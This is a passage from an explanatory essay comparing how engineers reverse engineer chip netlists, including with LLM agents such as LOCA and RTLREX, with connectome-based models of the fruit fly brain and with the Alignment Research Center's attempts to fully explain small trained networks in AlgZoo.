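| Flip-flops to registers | Flip-flops with the same control signals and the same neighbours | Designers store numbers in groups of, say, 8 or 32 bits and treat the bits alike |
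| Gates to modules | Groups of gates that behave like an adder, a counter or another standard part | A library of standard parts |
| Finding the controller | Flip-flops whose outputs loop back to their own inputs | A controller's next state depends on its present one |
| Modules to algorithm | The path of data through the modules while the chip runs | Realistic inputs, and often the chip's purpose |

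The step from transistors to gates is the most mechanical. In a chip like the 6502, a pull-up transistor holds a gate's output wire at high voltage, and other transistors can connect that wire to ground. If two of these are in series, the output falls only when both are on, which makes a NAND gate. If they are in parallel, either one can pull the output down, which makes a NOR gate. Anyone who knows these patterns can find every copy of them in a netlist. For newer chips, engineers often match photographs of the chip against a library of standard gates.

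Registers take more detective work, because a netlist doesn't label the flip-flops that belong together. Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, present a program that finds them from the flow of data:

1. It ignores what the gates between flip-flops do and notes only which flip-flops pass data to which others.
2. It starts with every flip-flop in a group of its own, then merges and splits groups according to shared traits, such as common control signals or common predecessors. No single trait is enough, since several unrelated registers may share a reset signal.
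3. It applies the traits in different combinations and lets the resulting groupings vote.
4. It repeats the process on the winning grouping until nothing changes.

DANA achieved "almost perfect recovery" of the registers on nine modern designs, including whole processors. Albartus and colleagues could confirm this because they had the original designs. An analyst who knows from a data sheet that the chip works with 32-bit numbers can also tell DANA to favour groups of that size.

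DANA works only from connections, like someone studying a connectome. It succeeds because designers build registers in regular ways, and it does worse when they don't. *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* (2022) describes deliberate changes to a design that made DANA group the registers incorrectly.

To identify a module, engineers usually guess what it does and then test the guess. But they don't know which input wire is which. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers has eight input wires, which could be in 40,320 different orders. Engineers can narrow these down because carries travel only upwards. Changing the lowest bit of a number can affect every bit of the sum, while changing the highest bit can affect only the top bits. Once engineers have a candidate, a program can prove that the gates give the same output as an adder for every possible input, but neuroscientists have no equivalent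 method.

Many analysts use HAL, an open-source program that includes DANA and tools for identifying modules, working out the order of bits and simulating the circuit. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) show in *HAL* how the program can expose a hidden circuit in an encryption chip. HAL locates the encryption circuit and draws its registers and the connections between them. In the example, the register that holds the secret key is connected directly to the output, which should never happen. An analyst then inspects those few connections by hand. To load a netlist at all, HAL needs a library that states what each type of gate does.

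### How often engineers succeed

In most research on netlists, the researchers produce an error-free netlist themselves from a known design, an advantage that a real investigator would lack. Karadağ and colleagues criticise this and other idealised assumptions. They could reproduce the key results of only 7 of the 187 papers, mostly because few researchers had published their programs and data.

Simon Klix and colleagues attempted a more realistic case in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023). They worked on the iPhone 7's FPGA, a chip whose circuit depends on a file loaded into it, without access to its design. They extended DANA to take account of structures they had already identified, such as arithmetic units. To get from modules to an algorithm, they fed the simulated circuit real inputs and traced the results by hand. They also wrote a program that translated the circuit's behaviour into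 Python.

Researchers have also studied how people reverse engineer hardware. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) gave eight students and one expert a netlist of 4,653 components and asked them to remove a watermark, a hidden circuit that proves who owns a design. Only 54 of the components were related to the watermark. The participants searched for suspicious structures, checked each candidate, and then altered the netlist. The expert took 162 minutes, and the fastest student, who had completed a 14-week course, took 169.

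These times are encouraging, but the participants knew what they were looking for and had a paper that explained how the watermark works. They did not need to understand the rest of the circuit. Becker and colleagues note that reverse engineers usually have such a narrow goal. *REVERSIM* (2023) reports that success on unfamiliar designs still depends largely on the analyst's experience and cognitive skills.

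### AI agents that read netlists

Language models have recently taken over much of this work. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, describe LOCA, a system that turns a netlist without names into readable code at the level of registers and arithmetic. For example, many connected gates might become code that adds one to a counter.

LOCA first divides the netlist into logic cones. To find a flip-flop's cone, a program traces backwards from its input through all the gates that feed it, stopping at other flip-flops or the chip's inputs. The gates in the cone determine the flip-flop's next value. LOCA groups the cones of related flip-flops and gives each group to a separate AI agent, which rewrites it as compact code. A checking program accepts the code only if it can prove that the code matches the gates. Other agents then combine and simplify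 the pieces.

A proof alone would set too low a bar, because a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass it. Efe and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the gate-level logic has gone:

R = 1 − (logic operators in the new code) / (logic operators in the netlist)

A copy of the netlist has an R of 0. If the netlist has 500 operators and the new code has 50, R is 90 per cent. They counted a recovery as successful only if the proof held and R exceeded 60 per cent.

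The researchers tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of them, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor. Both are larger than the 6502, but LOCA handles only designs with a single clock, and the 6502 has a two-phase clock. LOCA also recovered versions of published designs that the researchers had altered, so the models weren't just reproducing memorized designs.

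LOCA's results depended heavily on where it cut the netlist. When Efe and colleagues divided two of the circuits by other methods, such as looking for densely connected groups of gates, the models produced little more than copies, even when the pieces were about as large as the cones. Network scientists also look for densely connected groups in connectomes, and in the worm the resulting modules had little in common with the modules found in the measured signals.

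A further experiment shows how much depends on knowing what the parts do. Efe and colleagues gave each type of gate a false label, so that an AND gate might appear as an OR. Even in one of their smallest circuits, which normally has 43 gates, simulation still left 379 possible ways to match labels to functions. One model also produced compact code from wrong matches, so compact code didn't prove that a match was right. Modellers working from the worm's connectome have a similar problem when they must guess which synapses excite and which inhibit.

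Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, report an even higher success rate on circuits without memory, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Their system, which also has a language model in charge of specialised tools, recovered proven equivalents for all 30 circuits in a set from a 2022 engineering contest. One of its tools assumes that an output is a sum of simple terms and finds them by experiment. Suppose a circuit receives two numbers, a and b:

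- With both at 0 the output is 5, so the formula contains the constant 5.
- Raising a to 1 and then 2 gives 8 and 11, so it contains 3a.
- Changing b while a is 0 has no effect, so b doesn't appear alone.
- Setting both to 1 gives 10 rather than 8, so it contains 2ab.

The formula is 5 + 3a + 2ab, which a proof can then confirm or refute.

Circuits that don't fit such a formula need more thought. In one of the contest circuits, the tools found no answer and the model's first attempts failed the check. The model then tried inputs near a suspicious boundary. When two of the inputs added up to 511, they contributed 511 to the output, but when they added up to 512, they contributed −512. A signed 10-bit number overflows in this way, so the model corrected its code and the proof succeeded. The procedure resembles Benster's suggestion of stimulating a small circuit and observing its output. It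 also depends on knowing in advance that computers store numbers this way.

### The four tests applied to the chip

The methods that Jonas and Kording borrowed from neuroscience do poorly on all four tests. The lesion results come closest to passing one, since they list the effects of 3,510 interventions, but they provide little information about a fourth game. None of the methods would help anyone build a replacement for even one module.

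The engineers' methods do far better, and their results on the replacement test are stronger than any available for the worm or the crab. The code that LOCA recovers matches the original circuit for every possible sequence of inputs after a reset, whereas a lifelike simulated worm may differ from a real one in ways that nobody has checked. For the intervention test, Efe and colleagues asked a language model to make a small change to two of the circuits. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when it started from the recovered code and in 7 of 10 when it started from the netlist. The same model correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about another circuit when given versions close to the netlist, compared with more than 80 per cent when given compact ones. These experiments covered only a few circuits and tested a model's understanding rather than a person's.

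The engineers started with the same kind of wiring diagram as Jonas and Kording, so the diagram can't be what limited the neuroscience methods. Those methods made little use of what was already known about transistors, and none was used to search for anything in particular. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the processor has adders, they could have searched for them. Engineers do know about the adders, because processors are designed with them. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that reverse engineering takes a different path for engineered things than for minds and brains. One plausible reason is that engineers already know the standard parts of a processor, while nobody has a list of the standard parts evolution may use.

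On the explanation test, the automated tools don't produce the full account that undergraduates learn. They can reduce hundreds of gates to a few lines about counters and sums, but they don't identify the chip as a processor running a program. Karadağ and colleagues call the last step, working out what a recovered algorithm is for, "sensemaking". They found that researchers had hardly studied it and that the only proposed method was for experts to do it by hand.

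## Predicting fruit fly brain activity from wiring

Brenner passed over the fruit fly in the 1960s because its nervous system seemed too complex. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of the whole brain of an adult female fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The consortium has sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 cell types, compared with the worm's 118 classes.

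White and Southgate traced the worm's neurons by hand, but software traced most of the fly's, and fly researchers, trained proofreaders and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Other programs located the synapses and predicted from the images which transmitter each neuron releases. Modellers can use these predictions to guess whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. FlyWire's map largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, at least on cell types and strong connections, so it should be a reasonable guide to flies in general.

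A fuller map, covering the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fly, came out in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

The fruit fly provides the strongest evidence for the view that wiring diagrams can predict what brains do. Two models published in 2024 made many correct predictions without being trained on recordings of neural activity.

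### Simple neurons on the real wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of FlyWire's neurons. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron that fires in brief spikes, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

1. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts.
2. When a neuron fires, it pushes the voltage of every neuron it contacts up or down, depending on whether it excites or inhibits. The push is proportional to the number of synapses.
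3. The push fades, and the voltage leaks back towards −52.
4. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires. It then returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

With v for a neuron's voltage, g for the total push on it and time in milliseconds, the equations are:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Each incoming spike changes g by 0.275 × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1). By these equations, a resting neuron fires if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

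Shiu and colleagues assumed that neurons releasing GABA or glutamate inhibit and that all others excite. They took the other numbers from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275, so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so its firing indicates that a fly is about to eat.

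With the real connection strengths, sugar always activated MN9 in the simulations, but with shuffled strengths it did so in only 1 of 100. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with experiments on flies, including new ones in which they used light to switch chosen cell types on or off.

| Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types from earlier feeding experiments respond to sugar | Right for all ten |
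| Which of these ten can trigger feeding (all ten can) | The model identified eight |
| Which of the ten are necessary for feeding on sugar (five are) | The model identified three |
| Of 106 cell types, 11 lift the proboscis when switched on and 95 don't | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95 |
| Six cell types are necessary for the response to water and five others aren't | Right for five of the six and four of the five |

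Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with the experiments. The 106 cell types in the fourth row inflate this figure, because only 14 of them lifted the proboscis. Guessing "none" for every one would have been right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the model. Without those cell types, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

The model's most impressive predictions were unexpected. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mild salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding. It also correctly predicted that even strong activity in them, unlike a bitter taste, would not stop a fly from extending its proboscis to concentrated sugar.

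The other surprising prediction was about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1, a neuron that can trigger antennal grooming. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1, although synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups do. Recordings from aBN1 confirmed the prediction. In the simulation, JO-F has a weaker effect because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

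Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model fails to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, which in real flies probably happens because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model also misses the role of Usnea, a cell type that is necessary and sufficient for feeding. When the experimenters blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea, flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea signals with peptides, as RID does in the worm.

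The model's predictions depended more on which neurotransmitters were assumed to excite or inhibit than on the fitted strength per synapse. Raising or lowering that strength by 30 per cent left the accuracy at 88 or 85 per cent. But when the researchers made glutamate excitatory instead of inhibitory, the model no longer predicted that bitter taste or Ir94e neurons suppress feeding.

These results seem to conflict with those from the worm, where Randi's wiring-based simulation scored worse than guessing the average, but the two tests were very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether one neuron would switch another on or off in two circuits with known inputs and outputs, and they don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues scored the size of each response, using pairs of neurons from all over the worm's head. Their simulation also had some success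 at picking out the pairs with larger responses.

### Training the unknown strengths

A second group trained the values that a connectome leaves out instead of assuming them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the neurons that detect motion, in four steps:

1. They fixed the wiring. The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they combined earlier maps of small areas and repeated the result across 721 columns. This gave them 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They took the signs from gene activity.
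2. They made neurons of the same type share their unknown values. This left 734 free parameters: 65 response speeds, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths per synapse, one for each pair of connected types. (One cell type counts twice because its two parts work separately.)
3. They showed the model video clips and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small extra network read the answer from the neurons' activity. It saw only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.
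4. They repeated the training to get 50 copies with the same wiring but different values.

The model, known as flyvis, was trained only to detect motion, so recordings from real neurons were a fair test. Lappalainen and colleagues compared it with 26 published studies. Many visual neurons respond more strongly either to brightening or to dimming light. The median prediction across copies of the model was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The copy that performed best on the motion task got 30 right.

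The model also identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, and reproduced how they work. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion gets fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and delayed inhibition from the area above it. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the inhibition comes too late to stop the response. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, which then arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

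Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 parameters predicted the brightness preferences well and the direction of motion poorly. Trained models with only the connections between cell types, not the detailed wiring between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

The approach probably also depends on sparse wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They kept each network's wiring, discarded the connection strengths and retrained it. In networks with 10 per cent of the possible connections, the activity of the retrained units had a median correlation of 0.85 with that of the originals. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even rough measurements of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases.

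### When wiring and a task are not enough

The 50 copies of flyvis don't all work the same way. T4c cells prefer upward motion in real flies and in one group of copies, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so task error barely distinguished the copies that matched real flies from those that didn't. In the copies that preferred downward motion, two types of input neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for bright and dark.

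A chain of three neurons shows how this kind of ambiguity arises. Suppose A excites B, B excites C, and only C's activity matters for the task. Doubling the strength of the connection from A to B and halving the strength of the one from B to C leaves C's activity unchanged but doubles B's. The wiring and the task together therefore don't determine B's activity, though recording from B would reveal it.

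Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out more generally how much recording is necessary. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they treat one simulated network as the "brain" and give a second network the same wiring, but not the properties of the first network's neurons. They then train the second network to match recordings from some of the first network's neurons and check its predictions for the others. Two of their test networks used real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuit and one from the circuit that tracks the adult's direction.

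The number of recordings needed to remove the ambiguity depends on how complex the network's activity is. The theory also estimates which neurons are most worth recording. In flyvis, choosing the copies in which one cell type, T4c, prefers upward motion was enough to also select the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

### Testing explanations of the visual model

Flyvis is good for testing claims about mechanisms because researchers can remove any part of it and see what changes. Dhawan did this with the 50 published copies in *FlyHack* (October 2026), and also trained ordinary image-processing networks, with no fly wiring, on the same motion task for comparison.

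The first tests used visual illusions. Flies that see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps turn as if it were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 copies of flyvis would respond like a fly to both the pattern and its mirror image. None of the copies or the ordinary networks did. In another illusion, inverting the contrast at each step makes a moving pattern seem to reverse direction. Many copies of flyvis responded as if it had reversed at some speeds, but so did the ordinary networks, so the effect isn't evidence that the wiring matters.

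Dhawan also found that the copies' preferred directions often differ from those of real flies. Each copy has eight subtypes of T4 and T5 cell, giving 400 preferred directions in all. Only 190 were within 45 degrees of the real ones, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The ten copies that ranked best on the task did better, with 51 out of 80. Lappalainen and colleagues had based many of their comparisons on the ten best copies and had also found that copies with lower errors were more realistic.

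The next experiment tested a shortcut called attribution patching, which AI researchers also use. It uses the network's gradients (how much the output would change after a tiny change in each value) to estimate the effect of removing each connection without removing it. In ten copies of the network, Dhawan removed each of the 604 types of connection in turn and compared the results with the estimates.

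"Removing" a connection can mean setting its signal to zero or replacing it with its average from other videos. When the estimates and the removals both used the average, their rankings correlated at 0.87. When the estimates assumed zero but the removals used the average, the correlation was 0.13. Even the mismatched estimates identified the most important connections fairly well, but they predicted the size of most effects poorly.

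The most important connections also didn't form a small circuit. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connection types, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still gave roughly the same answer on at least six of eight test clips. Passing this test typically required 320 of the 604 types, even when they were ranked by the measured effect of removing each one.

Dhawan then looked for circuits made of whole cell types. The search started from the photoreceptors, the first layer of visual neurons, and T4 and T5. It added other types one at a time until at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept most of their normal direction tuning.

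| Test | Copies, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The search succeeded after adding at most 15 cell types | 25 |
| The motion pathway known from anatomy was enough by itself | 4 |
| Silencing T4 and T5 left at most two of eight test clips correct | 40 |
| Silencing T4 and T5 left at least six of eight correct | 2 |

The neuron Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful circuits, but the other neurons varied. The silencing results are harder to interpret because the network that reads out the motion normally gets some of its input directly from T4 and T5.

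The circuits also depended on what Dhawan counted as a part. In six copies, the search succeeded by adding four to nine cell types. Those cell types brought in 71 to 164 types of connection, but 13 to 31 were enough. When Dhawan also required the responses to be about the right size, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed.

Someone who studied only one copy could have reported a neat circuit that most other copies don't share. Dhawan therefore recommends that anyone reporting a circuit specify the trained copy, the kind of removal and the circuit's units. Karaneen and colleagues (2026), whom Dhawan cites, retrained flyvis and also found that good task performance doesn't reliably identify the copies that match real flies. The crab's stomach rhythm and small artificial networks pose a similar problem.

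### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" (quoted in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*). Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account, which lets readers distinguish what came from the wiring and what the team added.

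| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's model, which uses the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, though it hardly affects the behaviour |
| Body | An existing physics simulation with 87 joints |
| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between the brain and the body | Chosen by hand |

The connectome does contribute to the virtual fly's behaviour. When the fly touches sugar, the signal passes through the simulated wiring to MN9, and virtual dust on the antennae activates the grooming neurons in the same way. But Shiu's model could already produce both neural responses without a body. A few neurons then direct the trained controllers, whereas in a real fly over 1,000 neurons run from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon acknowledges that its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

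According to Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, the announcement also said the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with "95% accuracy". That figure matches the result for the 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis, not the 84 per cent for the other predictions.

Brunton's group posted its "digital sphinx", the worm brain that makes a virtual fly body walk, in response to Eon's video. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind flyvis, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that Eon's virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

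The male connectome prompted more demonstrations in September 2026, with virtual flies playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single track and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

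### How the fly models do on the four tests

The fly models do best on the intervention test. Shiu's model predicted what would happen when experimenters switched particular neurons on or off, including some unexpected effects. This evidence is broader than the evidence from the worm's touch circuit, but it comes from only two behaviours.

Both models partly pass the prediction test. Shiu's model can predict whether a taste will make a fly extend its proboscis, and flyvis can predict what many visual neurons respond to. Neither can predict what a whole fly will do next, because that also depends on hunger, learning and other internal states that the models leave out.

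These fly brain models don't pass the replacement test. Flyvis can estimate motion in a video, but so can a network with no fly wiring. Eon's virtual fly needs trained controllers to walk.

The explanation of T4 as fast excitation and delayed inhibition is short and fits the recordings. But biologists had already worked out much of it from experiments, and without recordings for comparison, nobody could have been sure which copies of flyvis to trust. John Tuthill, who worked on the digital sphinx, similarly argues in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

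A harder test is to explain neurons whose function nobody knows yet. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted directly from the fly's wiring that six little-studied cell types help it see shapes by detecting the orientation of lines and edges. Experimenters can check this prediction by recording from those cells.

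## Small neural networks whose every weight is known

Researchers modelling the fly had to assume or train the connection strengths, but those who study an artificial neural network already have all of them. The microprocessor's netlist was just as complete, but people had designed the chip from parts they knew, whereas nobody designs a trained network. If researchers can't explain a trained network with a few hundred weights, missing data can't be the reason, and its size is unlikely to be.

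In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning AI with human intentions, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. It offered them as test cases to researchers who hope to understand large language models completely. The Center's own researchers thought they more or less fully understood a network with 32 weights, but after working hard on one with 432, they could explain only part of it.

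### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that the Center has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, the correct answer is the fourth position. They are recurrent networks, which means that at each step the hidden units receive their own previous outputs as well as the next number. For a network with d hidden units and a list of n numbers, the equations are:

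h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0 to n − 1

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number the network reads at step t, hₜ is the list of the hidden units' outputs, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden units and n scores, W_hi holds d weights from the input to the hidden units, W_hh holds d² weights from each hidden unit to every hidden unit, including itself, and W_oh holds nd weights from the hidden units to the scores, for a total of d + d² + nd.

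| Hidden units (d) | Numbers in the list (n) | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracy figures are for lists of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve.

### Ten weights by hand

When the list has only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The easiest way to see how the ten-weight network finds it is to start with a tidier version, in which every weight is 1 or −1:

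1. After the first number, x₀, unit 1 holds x₀ if it is positive, and unit 2 holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative.
2. After the second number, x₁, unit 1 holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and unit 2 holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive.
3. The score for the first position is unit 1 minus unit 2. The score for the second position is unit 2 minus unit 1.

With the numbers 3 and 5, the units hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. This version always picks the correct position.

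The trained network works in the same way, but its weights are less tidy. One can rescale its hidden units so that the two input weights become 1 and −1, without changing any of its answers. If x₀ is positive, the units then end up holding:

unit 1 = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀)

unit 2 = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

In the trained network, p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Unit 1 favours the first position and unit 2 favours the second. Unit 1 is active alone only when x₁ is greater than r x₀, so x₁ is also greater than x₀ and the answer is right. Unit 2 is active alone only when x₁ is less than p x₀, and the answer is right again. The network can therefore make mistakes only when both units are active, which happens when the two numbers are fairly close.

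When both are active, the second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. The network would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

To turn this into an error rate, plot each pair of numbers as a point, with x₀ across and x₁ up. The correct answer changes along the diagonal line x₁ = x₀, but the network's answer changes along a line whose slope differs from the diagonal's by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, that makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Negative values of x₀ add a second wedge of about the same size. The network is wrong inside these two wedges, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle. With bell-curve inputs, a point is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is:

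(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

That is about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate the Center measured.

### A strict standard for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts an explanation of a network only if it leads to an estimate of how well the network performs. Researchers must deduce this estimate from the weights rather than run the network on examples and count its mistakes, because counting mistakes this way assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) calls such estimates "mechanistic", but says that ARC has no clear definition of the word beyond ruling out that assumption.

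A deduced estimate can still be poor. For example, without looking at any weights, someone could reason that the 432-weight network has ten positions to choose from and guess that it is right 10 per cent of the time. The Center therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One test is to compare a deduced estimate of a network's accuracy with an estimate from random sampling. If someone runs the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists, the share of correct answers will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy. A deduced estimate should be at least as close for the same amount of computation. The calculation for the ten-weight network easily passes this test, because it takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

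The other is surprise accounting, which counts how many coincidences an explanation depends on. The unit is the bit, and one bit is a fact that had an even chance of turning out the other way. For the ten-weight network, the Center counts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for whether a₀ or a₁ is larger in each of the four cases where only one unit is active
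- 22 bits for the two cases where both are active, because a match to 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) is worth 11 bits
- almost nothing for the accuracy itself, which the explanation predicts nearly exactly

The total is about 40 bits. (The 4 bits seem to count the comparisons with 1 twice, so 36 may be fairer.) The Center compares this total with how strongly training selected the weights, also measured in bits. If an explanation needs more coincidences than training could have produced, it must be missing some reason why they occur together. The Center thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the strength of selection, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. This is the least certain part of the argument because it rests on a judgement about training rather than a measurement.

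One could object that this standard is stricter than what people usually mean by understanding. Most readers would say they understood the ten-weight network once they saw that it subtracts one number from the other, well before the calculation with wedges. Nobody expects to use the worm's touch circuit to predict what percentage of touches the worm will ignore. An estimate could also meet the standard without giving anyone insight. The Center partly concedes this by describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

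The standard makes more sense given that the Center hopes to use it to estimate the probability of dangerous behaviour so rare that no test would trigger it. A plausible account of what a network generally does doesn't help with that. The standard is a demanding version of the prediction test and only partly a version of the explanation test.

### Thirty-two weights, then 432

The ten-weight analysis checked the network's behaviour case by case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for a longer list the checks would soon involve more bits than the weights. For the 32-weight network, the Alignment Research Center therefore looked for approximate symmetries that let one calculation cover several cases. This produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, one needing more computation than the other, and both roughly matched the accuracy found by sampling. The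 researchers think they more or less fully understand this network but are less sure than they were about the ten-weight one.

With 432 weights, even that approach needs too many checks, so they searched for features, as interpretability researchers do in larger models. They found a group of hidden units that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, three of these units would hold roughly the following values:

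| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. Unit 7 holds how far the latest number is below that largest number.

Units 6 and 1 do something similar to unit 7, except that each ignores one of the recent numbers when working out the largest. This is useful for the task because leaving out 5 from the list changes the largest number to 4, the second-largest in the full list, while leaving out 3, 1 or 4 doesn't change it.

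The researchers managed to describe only these five units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, which makes them hard to separate into groups. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the small errors add up over ten steps. Without that, researchers can't use the explanation to estimate the network's accuracy, so it is incomplete by the Center's standard.

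### Attempts by readers

The Center challenged others to use the 432-weight network's weights to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. At least two readers of the announcement posted partial explanations of the network.

One reader found that the values feeding units 1, 6, 7 and 8 follow a fairly simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits with an R² of 0.992. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

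The other, Martin Keane, set every number in the list to zero except the two largest. The network then got every answer right, and its workings became easier to see. Removing almost any unit badly damaged its accuracy. He also found that the network seems to store its answer in one of two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

After Keane posted a fuller account of how the network stores positions, someone replied that he seemed to be getting close to an estimate of its accuracy, but would need to deduce correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then reported that, after a large number, the units switch on and off in a fairly stable pattern. Once that pattern is known, each step of the network is just multiplication and addition, and the steps can be combined into one. He wasn't sure this was quite what the Center had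 asked for.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge so far. As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center had not posted an announcement that anyone had. In June, one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View* that the Center did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem when it came to identifying and using the structure that training creates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of an untrained network, whose weights are still random, without running it on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, roughly how the units' values will be distributed. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases it needed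 less than a hundredth as much.

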